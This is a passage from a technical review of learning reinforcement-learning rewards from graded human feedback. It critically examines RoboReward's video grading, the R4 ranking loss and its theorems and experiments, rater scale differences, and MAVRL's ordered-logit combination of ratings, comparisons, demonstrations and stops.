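| RoboReward 8B, trained for this purpose | 0.67 |
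| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the least accurate | 1.61 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may partly reflect its own influence on the reference grades. It helped create and check many of them, and the human checkers saw its reasoning before they accepted or rejected a grade.

Most of the source videos used by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues showed successes, the opposite of the imbalance an untrained agent produces. They created examples with lower grades by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had followed only partly or not at all. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Unlike resampling, this approach can supply grades that are missing from the data.

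A model with an average error below one grade can still make serious mistakes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that had opened it. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that should have put an onion in a pot but moved an egg instead. The correct grade was 1, but the two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5.

Such mistakes limited how much a real robot arm could learn. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues started with a policy that rarely succeeded, trained it with rewards from a person or from one of two models, and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

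| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person gave only success or failure, while the models used five grades, so the table doesn't compare them on the same scale.

Models agree more closely with people when they judge text. In *$R^3$* (2026), three models scored 100 written responses from a model that reasons about robot tasks. They matched the majority of three people on 90 to 93 of the responses, while the individual people matched it on an average of 94.7. Video is harder to grade consistently. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), three open models rated robot videos from 1 to 5, and even a pair selected for its higher agreement agreed only moderately.

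Researchers disagree about whether to ask these models for grades at all. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that models are better at recognising success than at scoring progress. They skip episodes that never come close to success, which also avoids collecting thousands of uninformative "bad" grades. For the rest, they show the model a picture of the finished task and ask only whether the robot succeeded. On a tap-closing task, the picture raised accuracy from 42% to 100%. On 12 MetaWorld tasks, their agents beat five methods based on progress scores, including RoboReward. But the agents also received a separate reward for following a generated video of the task, so the result doesn't show that two grades are better than five.

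Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found the reverse in simulation. Policies improved faster when a trained model predicted five levels of progress than when it predicted success or failure. True success-or-failure rewards worked about as well as the five predicted levels, so the policies didn't need the finer scale. The five levels probably helped because a small mistake only turns a 5 into a 4, whereas any mistake on two levels turns success into failure. This advantage depends on treating the grades as evenly spaced numbers, which their rubric doesn't justify because it only describes each level in words.

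## Grades as ranks: R4

A reward model can also learn from the order of the grades alone, as in Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor's method, Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning (R4). The model has to rank a good ride above an acceptable one and an acceptable one above a bad one, but the loss doesn't specify by how much. In practice, R4 still makes some assumptions about the distances between grades through how it smooths its rankings and averages mistaken grades.

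### One trajectory from each grade

R4 draws one trajectory at random from each grade. In the hospital, that means one bad ride, one acceptable ride and one good ride. The reward model predicts a discounted return for each, and the algorithm ranks the returns from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest. If trajectory $i$ has rank $q_i$ and grade $c_i$, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

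Suppose the nurse gave three rides the grades 1, 2 and 0, and the model's returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The ride graded 2 is ranked correctly and the other two are swapped, so the loss is $(1+0+1)/3=2/3$. The loss would be 0 for the correct order and 8/3 for the reverse order.

Each draw contains exactly one trajectory per grade, so the correct ranks always equal the grades. Sampling this way also gives rare grades as much weight as common ones, as stratified sampling does in ERL-VLM. A single draw is a noisy sample of the data, so Kharyal and colleagues combine 64 draws in each update. R4 does not require class boundaries.

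### Ranks with a slope

A neural network learns by small adjustments, so it needs a loss that changes gradually with the predicted returns. A loss based on exact ranks doesn't, because raising a return from 1.2 to 1.3 changes no ranks unless it overtakes another return, and then two ranks change abruptly. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually, and computes them with the fast method introduced in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020).

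Three trajectories have six possible rankings: (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 1) and so on. Plotted as points in space, these are the corners of a flat hexagon $\mathcal P$. The soft ranks are the point of the hexagon closest to the list of predicted returns $\hat R$, after dividing the returns by a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$:

$$q=\arg\min_{\mu\in\mathcal P}\big\|\mu-\hat R/\varepsilon\big\|^2$$

If neighbouring returns differ by at least $\varepsilon$, the closest point is a corner and the soft ranks are exact. Kharyal and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1, so returns of 0, 1.5 and 3 get the ranks 0, 1 and 2. Returns of 0, 0.4 and 3 get the ranks 0.3, 0.7 and 2, because the first two returns differ by less than 1.

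With two grades, the loss depends only on $d$, the return of the good ride minus the return of the bad one. For $d$ between −1 and 1,

$$L=\frac{(1-d)^2}{4}$$

Above that range the loss is 0, and below it the loss is 1. Training pushes the good ride up until it is one unit above the bad ride, and then stops. The loss is also flat when the model puts the bad ride more than one unit above the good one, so this pair can't correct the mistake. A network can therefore learn from a draw only while some of the draw's ranks are inexact, although the theory of R4 is simplest when they are exact.

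R4 can escape through other draws, in which the returns are closer together. In tests where the agent learned alongside the reward model, Kharyal and colleagues also penalised large rewards, which keeps the returns close. This penalty tends to make R4 space the grades evenly, as the class-based loss does with three grades. If a network could set every trajectory's return separately, the smallest returns that satisfy the ranking loss would put neighbouring grades exactly one unit apart.

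Blondel and colleagues had already used a squared gap between soft ranks and correct ranks to train models that put labels in order. Soft ranks did better than fitting the model's outputs directly to the ranks on 15 of 21 datasets, about as well on four and worse on two. Kharyal and colleagues' tests don't show how much the ranking step contributes, because they include no comparison with plain regression on grades, the simple approach that Metz, Geiszl and colleagues used.

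### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that the grades contain no mistakes, that the true reward is among those the model can represent, and that the ranks are exact. Under these conditions, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it gives every trajectory a higher return than any trajectory with a lower grade.

A reward function with the correct order minimises the loss. The returns of any trajectories R4 draws then increase with their grades. Their ranks are 0, 1, …, $n-1$ in the same order as the grades, so each rank equals its grade and every squared gap is 0. A sum of squares can't be negative, so no function has a lower loss.

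The converse holds because the true reward has a loss of 0, so every minimiser also has a loss of 0. A minimiser's ranks therefore match the grades in every possible draw. Any two trajectories with different grades appear together in some draw, so the minimiser orders every such pair correctly.

Kharyal and colleagues call this set of solutions complete and minimal. It contains every reward function consistent with the grades, and no loss could narrow it further without an additional assumption. A loss that counted wrongly ordered pairs would have the same minimisers, so the guarantee is not unique to squared gaps between ranks.

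The true reward may not minimise the class-based loss of White and colleagues, because the loss pulls returns with the same grade together. Suppose the true returns of two acceptable rides are 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three equal classes and $k=30$, each ride has a loss of 0.24. Predicting 0.5 for both lowers each loss to 0.07, so if the network can do that, the true reward does not minimise the loss. The proof by Kharyal and colleagues relies on returns being pulled towards the midpoint of each class. This is exact only for the middle grade, but their conclusion holds.

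With soft ranks, R4 can also exclude the true reward if neighbouring grades are less than one unit apart. This is less serious because multiplying every reward by the same positive constant widens the gaps without changing which policy is best.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the distances between grades. Any values that rise with the grade minimise the loss. R4 is guaranteed to keep the true reward as a candidate, but it may learn another reward that would lead the hospital to choose a different policy.

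Any order within a grade also minimises the loss. Kharyal and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage over the class-based loss, which draws all good rides towards the same return. The freedom helps if whatever separates good rides from acceptable ones also separates the best rides from other good ones, but the grades can't be used to check this. The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour outside the graded data. For that, they describe a penalty on high rewards for unfamiliar actions, but did not use it in their experiments.

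Mistaken grades require a separate analysis. If a trajectory would receive an average grade of $m$ from repeated grading, its expected loss is

$$E\big[(q-c)^2\big]=(q-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(c)$$

Only the first term depends on the model, so the best rank is the average grade. R4 can therefore recover the correct order even when raters often make mistakes, as long as better trajectories get higher grades on average.

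But an average depends on the numbers attached to the grades. Suppose the nurse always calls one ride acceptable, and calls another bad 40% of the time and good 60% of the time. If bad, acceptable and good count as 0, 1 and 2, the rides average 1 and 1.2, so the second ranks higher. If good counted as 1.5 instead, the second ride would average 0.9 and the order would reverse. So when grades contain mistakes, assuming even spacing can affect the order of the rides as well as the distances between them. A statistical model of the nurse's mistakes could estimate the spacing instead.

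R4 chooses trajectories by the grades they received, a complication that Kharyal and colleagues leave out. If the nurse has graded only one ride as good, and did so by mistake, that ride appears in every draw.

### When the ranks are approximate

A second theorem allows each rank to be wrong by up to $\delta$, and accepts any reward function with a loss of at most $\delta^2$. It requires

$$\delta<\frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2}$$

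For three grades the limit is about 0.45, and for twelve it is 0.29.

Kharyal and colleagues illustrate soft ranks in the conference version with an example that breaks this limit. The values 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 are given the soft ranks 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. The exact ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the largest error is 0.7. Those soft ranks can't be real outputs, because three soft ranks always add up to 3 and these add up to 4.7. With $\varepsilon=1$, the values are far enough apart that the correct soft ranks equal the exact ranks. The example is probably a slip and is not evidence against the method.

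Near ties are a problem for the theorem. Two equal returns share a rank halfway between two whole numbers, so each rank is off by 0.5, which exceeds the limit. Suppose the model predicts returns of 0.01 for a bad ride, 0 for an acceptable one and 5 for a good one. The soft ranks are 0.505, 0.495 and 2, and the loss is 0.170. That is below $0.45^2\approx0.20$, so someone who applied the theorem without checking its condition would accept a model that ranks two rides in the wrong order.

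Blondel and colleagues proved that soft ranks never reverse the order of the values, which gives a safer test. If two neighbouring grades are in the wrong order, the loss is lowest when both soft ranks are halfway between the two correct ranks, and this adds $1/(2n)$. Any draw with a loss below $1/(2n)$, or 0.167 for three grades, must therefore have the correct order, however blurred its ranks are.

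### Tests on fixed data

Kharyal and colleagues first trained reward models on fixed sets of graded trajectories, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of choosing which trajectories to grade. An agent trained on the true reward had produced the trajectories, and a program graded them by their returns. Each set had the same number of trajectories from each grade. The researchers then trained new agents on the learned rewards, with five runs per method.

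| Task | Grades | Final return, R4 | Final return, class-based loss | p-value, final return | p-value, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a robot arm | 4 | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 4 | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 6 | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. The paper's text describes R4 as significantly better on at least one measure in every task, with p-values below 0.03, but the lowest p-value for Reacher is 0.040. Testing two measures also gives each task two chances to show a difference, so the evidence from Reacher is weak. R4's average was higher in all three tasks.

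In Reacher, R4's results changed little with the number of grades. R4 also tolerated far more wrong grades in the pendulum task, where it did about as well with 80% of the grades moved up or down by one as the class-based loss did with 10% moved. These mistakes were equally likely in either direction, so they largely cancel in the average grade, which R4 fits. The test doesn't cover a rater who becomes steadily stricter or more generous.

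### Tests with an agent that is still learning

In the online tests, the agent learned while a program graded 50-step segments of its behaviour. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the class-based method and with PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which learn from comparisons. The table gives the average final return over five runs.

| Task | R4 | Class-based | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
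| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Giving every method the same number of answers favoured comparisons, because each one covers two segments. But it also favoured R4 in one respect, because its program used 10 to 17 grades. A grade on a 17-point scale can carry up to 4.1 bits, while a strict comparison can carry only one. For the walking task, the program at first changed the grade whenever a low return rose by 10 on a scale up to 1,000. A person probably couldn't see such small differences.

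Kharyal and colleagues report that R4's final returns were significantly higher than those of all four other methods on four tasks, all but the two Quadruped tasks. They used a significance threshold of 0.0125 to allow for four comparisons per task. Their p-values are consistent with a calculation that used 50 values per method, although each method had only five training runs, and several measurements from the same run are not independent. For the walking Walker, they report a p-value of 0.005 for the difference between R4 and QPA. With the same averages and spreads but only five values per method, it would be about 0.4.

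The p-values for learning speed do fit five runs per method. By these values, R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods only on the standing Humanoid task, whereas the paper's text claims this for three tasks. R4's large leads in the table are still encouraging, but five runs are too few to establish most of them at the chosen threshold. The class-based method also did poorly on Walker, where it had beaten comparisons in the tests by White and colleagues, so the settings and the number of answers probably matter a lot.

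R4 also had help from its own schedule and sampling rules for grading, while the other methods kept their usual ones. It collected grades more often early in training. From the latest 50 trajectories, it took a third of its sample from the 30% with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%. It then selected either a random segment or the segment with the highest predicted return for grading. When Kharyal and colleagues gave the other methods R4's schedule, those methods did no better and sometimes worse.

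On two of the three tasks in an ablation, R4 did about as well without either addition. One addition was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave small but consistent gains. The ranking loss therefore seems to account for much of the result, although the ablation didn't test the changing set of grades separately.

For the running Cheetah, R4's agents ran better than those from all three comparison methods, although R4's learned reward agreed less with the true reward about the order of trajectories. The agreement score was 0.60 for R4 and 0.81 to 0.88 for the others, where 1 means identical orders. This may be partly because each method was scored on the trajectories from its own training, so the methods were not ranking the same behaviour.

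### Changing the grades during training

On a fixed scale, nearly all of an untrained agent's behaviour may get the lowest grade. In the online tests, Kharyal and colleagues therefore began with narrow grades for poor behaviour and merged some of them after the first 40 ratings. For the Walker walking task, they merged three grades covering returns from 0 to 30 into one. The program could also add a grade when a return fell outside the existing range.

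R4 can accommodate such changes to the grades because it uses only their order. If the nurse meets a ride worse than anything she has called "bad", she can add "dangerous" below "bad", and the algorithm renumbers the grades from 0 to 3. Merging grades is equally simple, but it discards the order between the rides in them. Splitting a grade takes more work because someone must assign each old ride to one of the new grades.

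Changing the list of grades doesn't correct for changing standards. If the nurse becomes stricter and gives a ride a lower grade than an identical earlier one, R4's training still favours ranking the earlier ride higher. Kharyal and colleagues relate their changing grades to the way people adjust their internal standards, but the method records only changes to the list of grades.

### Eight people and 100 grades

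Of the eight people in the human study, seven graded Reacher and six graded Hopper. They watched a fixed set of 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and could replay or skip any clip. Kharyal and colleagues randomly chose 100 of each person's grades per task, then used them to train five reward models and five agents with each method.

Participants used their 4 to 12 grades very unevenly. Some gave a particular grade to only one clip, which then appears in every draw under R4, so a single judgement can have a large influence. People also often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that people express preferences that the built-in reward misses, but it could equally be inconsistency. They measured success by the built-in reward, so their results can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

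| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, class-based loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.0055 |

R4 also learned faster in both tasks, with all four p-values below 0.006. In Hopper, the p-values are consistent with tests on six values per method, one for each participant, which is the right unit for judging whether the result would hold for other people. In Reacher, they are consistent with tests on only five values per method, although seven people took part. If those values came from the five training runs, the test shows that retraining on the same people's grades would probably give a similar result, but not that using other people's grades would.

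Both tests also treat the two methods' results as coming from separate groups, but each person's grades trained both methods. A test on the difference between the methods within each person would have suited the design better.

The participants were not typical users either. Seven of the eight had a background in computing or AI, including three in reinforcement learning. They had also read guidance on which movements were better, which probably made their grades more alike.

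Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 out of 7, with mental demand at 2.29 and insecurity at 1.29, but they rated their own success at only 4.86. These averages are consistent with seven completed questionnaires, but at most five people can have answered, because the first three participants never received the questionnaire. Some people probably filled it in once for each task.

### When people use the scale differently

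Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they did not have to decide whether one person's 3 meant the same as another's. A hospital with several nurses would probably want to combine their grades. If a lenient nurse gives an ordinary ride a 2 and a strict nurse gives the same ride a 1, pooling the grades makes R4 rank two identical rides differently. A simple remedy, which Kharyal and colleagues did not test, would be to take each draw from one nurse's grades. The loss would then compare only rides graded by the same nurse, and each nurse could use a different number of grades.

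Many researchers keep only each person's ranking for the same reason. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this can waste information even when nothing is known about how people use the scale, except that better items get higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Rankings are useless because no reviewer has seen both items. Wang and Shah choose the item with the higher score with probability

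$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is a function that rises with the gap between them but stays below 1.

Suppose a lenient nurse would score ride A 0.9 and ride B 0.7, and a strict nurse would score them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient nurse gets A and the strict nurse gets B, A correctly scores 0.8 higher. If they swap rides, B wrongly scores 0.4 higher. The larger gap is the correct one, so it helps to trust larger gaps more. With $w(x)=x/(1+x)$, the rule picks A 54% of the time, whereas always choosing the higher score picks A half the time. The gain is small in this example, and it matters most when each person judges very few items. After 100 grades from one nurse, R4 already has thousands of ordered pairs.

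With more ratings per person, an algorithm can estimate how each one uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 people who had scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. For each person, Raj fitted a slope and an offset that turn the reward model's output into that person's score. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the average for everybody:

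$$\hat\alpha_j=\omega_j\,\alpha_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\alpha^{\text{all}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

Here $\alpha_j^{\text{own}}$ is the slope fitted to person $j$ alone, $\tau^2$ measures how much the true slopes vary between people, and $V_j$ measures the uncertainty in person $j$'s estimate. If $\tau^2 = V_j$, the result lies halfway between the person's own slope and the average.

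The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with separate estimates for each person, and 23.3 with the adjusted estimates. So people did use the scale differently, but most of the error had other causes. Such corrections don't always help. Wang and Shah cite John Langford, a programme chair of the ICML machine learning conference in 2012, who generally found that normalising reviewers' scores did harm.

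Raj's correction almost never changes the order of one person's predicted scores, because only one of the 1,394 adjusted slopes was negative. The correction would therefore make little difference to R4 trained on a single nurse's grades, but it could help methods that pool scores from several nurses or use the distances between scores.

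## Grades combined with other feedback: MAVRL

When grades contain mistakes, R4 averages the grades as if they were evenly spaced. The ordered logit, the standard statistical model of graded answers, uses the mistakes to estimate the spacing. If the nurse calls a ride acceptable one day and an identical ride good the next, the ride's quality is probably near the border between the two grades. The model also gives every grade a probability, which lets an algorithm combine grades with other feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to learn a single reward from ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops.

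### A hidden score and its thresholds

The ordered logit assumes that every ride has a hidden score, which here is its return $R$. A random error shifts the score each time the nurse judges the ride, and she gives the grade whose range contains the shifted score. Thresholds $\psi_1<\dots<\psi_{n-1}$ separate the ranges. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal, the probability of grade $i$ is

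$$P(i\mid R)=F(\psi_{i+1}-R)-F(\psi_i-R)$$

where $F$ is the logistic function, $\psi_0=-\infty$ and $\psi_n=\infty$.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1 and a ride has a return of 0.5. The probability of "bad" is then $F(-1.5)\approx0.18$. Since $F(0.5)\approx0.62$, the probability of "acceptable" is about $0.62-0.18=0.44$, and the probability of "good" is about $1-0.62=0.38$.

Training on the cross-entropy loss moves the return according to a simple rule:

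$$\frac{\partial \log P(i\mid R)}{\partial R}=P(\text{lower grade})-P(\text{higher grade})$$

If the nurse calls this ride good, the slope is 0.62 and training raises the return. If she calls it bad, the slope is −0.82 and training lowers the return. If she calls it acceptable, the slope is $0.18-0.38=-0.20$, so the return falls slightly towards 0, the midpoint between the thresholds. The return of a good ride has no such stopping point, so training keeps raising it, but the slope shrinks as the return grows.

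### What the grades determine

Suppose the nurse grades many copies of one ride and calls 18% of them bad, 44% acceptable and 38% good. The log-odds of a grade below "acceptable" are $\log(0.18/0.82)\approx-1.5$, and the log-odds of a grade below "good" are $\log(0.62/0.38)\approx0.5$, so the two thresholds must be about 2 units apart. The width of "acceptable" here comes from how often the nurse's errors move a ride across it, whereas White and colleagues place their class boundaries by counting grades.

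The unit of distance is the size of the nurse's errors, which the model assumes is the same for all rides. Distances therefore measure how reliably she can tell rides apart, which may not match how much the differences matter. A jerky start is easy to see, so the model may put jerky and smooth rides far apart even if patients hardly mind. It may also put a near miss behind the robot close to a safe ride, because the near miss is easy to overlook. The hospital can use the ordered logit to judge whether steady acceptable rides are better than a mixture of good and bad ones, but only if it treats the nurse's consistency as a measure of value.

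The grades don't determine the overall level of the returns, because adding 3 to every return and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If all the graded segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step shifts their returns equally, so the grades don't determine that constant either. The constant matters when the robot can end a ride early, because a high one rewards it for driving in circles and a low one for stopping as soon as possible.

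Perfectly consistent grades also don't determine the scale of the return and thresholds. In the example, doubling the return and both thresholds raises the probability of "acceptable" from 0.44 to 0.68, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if every score already lies between the right thresholds, scaling up the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so training has no finite solution. The proof concerns graded comparisons, but the same argument applies to grades. An algorithm has to add a penalty or a prior assumption to keep the scale from growing indefinitely.

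### Thresholds for each nurse

Raters can have different thresholds. If a lenient nurse's are −1 and 1 and a strict nurse's are 0 and 2, the ride with a return of 0.5 has a 38% chance of a "good" from the lenient nurse and an 18% chance from the strict one. A reward model with separate thresholds for each nurse can learn from both without attributing the strict nurse's lower grades to worse rides. It could also let each nurse's thresholds change slowly over time, in case their standards drift.

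This works only if the nurses grade similar rides. If one works on a crowded ward and the other on an empty one, lower grades on the crowded ward could mean worse driving or a stricter nurse. Baur and colleagues use one set of thresholds for all ratings, though they note that an algorithm could infer such settings from the data.

### Four formulas for one reward

MAVRL (Multi-Feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning) has a formula for the probability of each kind of feedback, given the reward. It uses the ordered logit for ratings and the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a constant $\beta$ multiplies the returns, and a larger $\beta$ means the person makes fewer mistakes.

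For demonstrations, the formula assumes that a person usually picks the action with the highest long-run value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best average return the robot can achieve after taking action $a$. If pushing past a bed, waiting and going around it have $Q^*$ values of 0, 1 and 2, a demonstrator with $\beta=1$ chooses to go around the bed 67% of the time.

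Stops are the fourth signal. Baur and colleagues assume that the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up. If $\Delta_t$ is the value lost by the action at step $t$, the probability of a stop at step $\tau$, given no earlier stop, is

$$h_\tau=1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\,\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the person is and $\rho$ how quickly old mistakes fade. With $\lambda=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and a loss of 0.4 at each of the first two steps, the chance of a stop is 33% at the first step. If the person lets the robot continue, it rises to 45% at the second. A ride without a stop is also evidence, because it suggests that the mistakes were small.

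By Bayes' rule, the algorithm can multiply the probabilities of all the answers by a prior, the distribution over rewards before any feedback. Multiplying the answers' probabilities together assumes that the answers are independent once the reward is known. This assumption fails if the nurse overlooks a collision when she grades a ride and overlooks it again when she compares that ride with another.

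### How MAVRL infers the reward

Applying Bayes' rule exactly would require summing over every possible reward function. MAVRL approximates the result with a neural network that gives each state and action a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. "Amortized" means that one network does this for all states, instead of being fitted to each one separately. A second network estimates the long-run values $Q$, which appear in the formulas for demonstrations and stops.

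In each round of training, the algorithm takes a batch of every kind of feedback and draws a random reward for each step from the network's distribution. It adds these rewards up along the rides and computes how probable the person's answers would have been. It then adjusts both networks to increase

$$\sum_m \mathbb E\big[\log p_m(y\mid R,Q)\big]-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+\lambda_{\text{TD}}\,L_{\text{TD}}$$

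The first term covers the answers $y$ for each kind of feedback $m$. The second is a KL penalty that keeps the network's distribution $q$ near the prior $p$, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is 0 for a step with those values and 2.3 for a step with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty fixes the level of the reward and keeps its scale from growing without limit. The last term keeps the two networks consistent with each other. If $Q$ is 5 now and 4 after the next step, and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for the step should be about $5-0.9\times4=1.4$.

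The assumed noise settings act as weights between kinds of feedback, because a higher $\beta$ makes each comparison or demonstration count for more. Baur and colleagues nevertheless present the lack of hand-set weights as a main advantage. The objective as printed also averages over the answers of each kind before adding the kinds together, so one demonstration counts as much as 64 ratings combined, whereas Bayes' rule would count each answer once. The search over training settings included an option for importance weighting, which may correct this.

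### What ratings added

In the tests, programs generated all the feedback from built-in rewards. For ratings, a program set the thresholds to split the segments' average rewards into five equal-sized groups, then drew one of five grades from the ordered logit. The ratings therefore followed the model that MAVRL assumes. The printed algorithm never updates the thresholds, so the tests probably gave MAVRL the correct ones, which nobody would know for a real nurse.

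The tasks were three standard control problems and three small grid worlds, each with a goal and two with cliffs or traps. On a 10-by-10 grid, the learned reward differed by type of feedback. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the cells around it. Demonstrations determined the reward only along the expert's path. Comparisons sometimes gave a high reward to cells that the agent merely passed through often, and stops marked the dangerous areas.

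Baur and colleagues first gave each kind of feedback its own fixed number of answers: 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration in the grids. They scored the resulting policies from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for a policy trained on the true reward. Adding ratings to comparisons raised the average score in all six tasks, from 59.2 to 91.9 in the grid with a cliff, but it also doubled the number of answers.

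A second test gave every model the same total number of answers, 256 in LunarLander and 64 in the other tasks.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Comparisons and ratings | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 64.9 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 58.8 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
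| Grid with traps | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot, swinging up a pendulum | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| CartPole, balancing a pole | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 41.2 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

When the budgets were equal, adding ratings to comparisons no longer helped much, so most of the earlier gain probably came from the extra answers. Ratings were most useful when combined with demonstrations. This combination was clearly best in the first two grids. That fits the patterns in the learned rewards, since demonstrations show a route and ratings show how good other places are. In LunarLander, however, demonstrations did better on their own.

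Acrobot and CartPole are weak tests of learning from ratings because their built-in rewards are nearly constant. Acrobot gives −1 for each step until the pendulum is up, and CartPole gives +1 for each step the pole stays up, so a learned reward mostly needs the right sign. The budgets count a demonstration and a rating as one answer each, although a demonstration contains many actions and a rating is a single number. The researchers also chose how to divide the budget and train each model by checking the results against the true reward, which a hospital couldn't do.

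MAVRL took about 5 seconds per reward model in the grids, compared with 155 for the standard sampling method for Bayesian inference. MAVRL also did better than training a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaging their outputs, scoring 100 against 54.9 in the grid with a cliff.

### When one source misleads

Baur and colleagues also corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without adjusting the model to account for this. With extra noise in the ratings, the model that used all four kinds of feedback still scored 100 in the cliff and sparse-reward grids. They conclude that the other feedback compensated. Another explanation is that the ratings weren't needed there, because a model using only demonstrations and stops had scored 99.2 and 100.

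The demonstrations were the weak point because the model assumed near-perfect choices, while the corrupted demonstrator chose almost at random. Scores fell from 100 to 38.1 in the grid with a cliff and to 50.0 in the one with sparse rewards. In both grids, a single bad demonstration outweighed 64 ratings, 64 comparisons and 256 stops. A nurse who grades rides well but steers badly could cause the same problem, so the assumed reliability of each source needs checking before an algorithm combines them.

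Low scores in these grids are hard to interpret. When the researchers corrupted the comparisons, the simulated rater chose almost at random, yet a model trained on those comparisons alone still averaged 46.9 in the grid with a cliff. A model trained on correct ratings alone had averaged 41.1. The difference could easily be chance, since the 46.9 comes from ten runs and has a standard error of 14.5, but the result shows that an average of 40 or 50 doesn't prove that a model learned from its feedback.

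### Ratings as numbers beside five other signals

Metz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MAVRL, had earlier compared their regression on ratings with separate reward models for five other kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a given segment, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description was a score for a whole group of similar states and actions. They trained each reward model on 10,000 simulated answers, except that demonstrations and corrections came from expert policies.

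The ten environments were six with simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. Ratings were competitive, but Metz and colleagues don't identify them as the best signal in any environment. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. In Swimmer and Ant, agents trained on feedback did considerably worse than agents trained on the true reward.

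For the six simulated bodies, the rewards learned from ratings correlated strongly with the true reward. The simulated ratings made this likely because they were evenly spaced, as the regression assumes. The correlation also predicted the agent's performance poorly. In Ant, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward but produced mediocre agents, while in Humanoid, agents came close to expert level despite much weaker correlations.

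Noise reduced the correlation more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. The agents were often less affected than the reward models. The way the researchers added noise helps to explain this difference for ratings. They drew each noisy rating from a normal distribution centred on the correct rating and cut off at 1 and 10. At a noise level of 0.5, the distribution has a standard deviation of 5 points before the cut, so a correct 10 averages about 6.6 and a correct 1 about 4.4. Regression on many such ratings shrinks the differences between predicted ratings but keeps their order.

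The number of answers mattered more. With smaller datasets, performance dropped noticeably for ratings but relatively little for comparisons. This result may overstate how well comparisons work, because the program had left out the ones people find hardest, those between segments with nearly equal returns.

Metz and colleagues also combined the six reward models by putting their outputs on a common scale and averaging them. In HalfCheetah the combined model matched the best single kind of feedback, but in Walker it did no better than a typical one. Neither study compares the ordered logit with plain regression on the same ratings, so they don't show that MAVRL's advantage over averaging comes from how it treats grades.

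### Saying how much better

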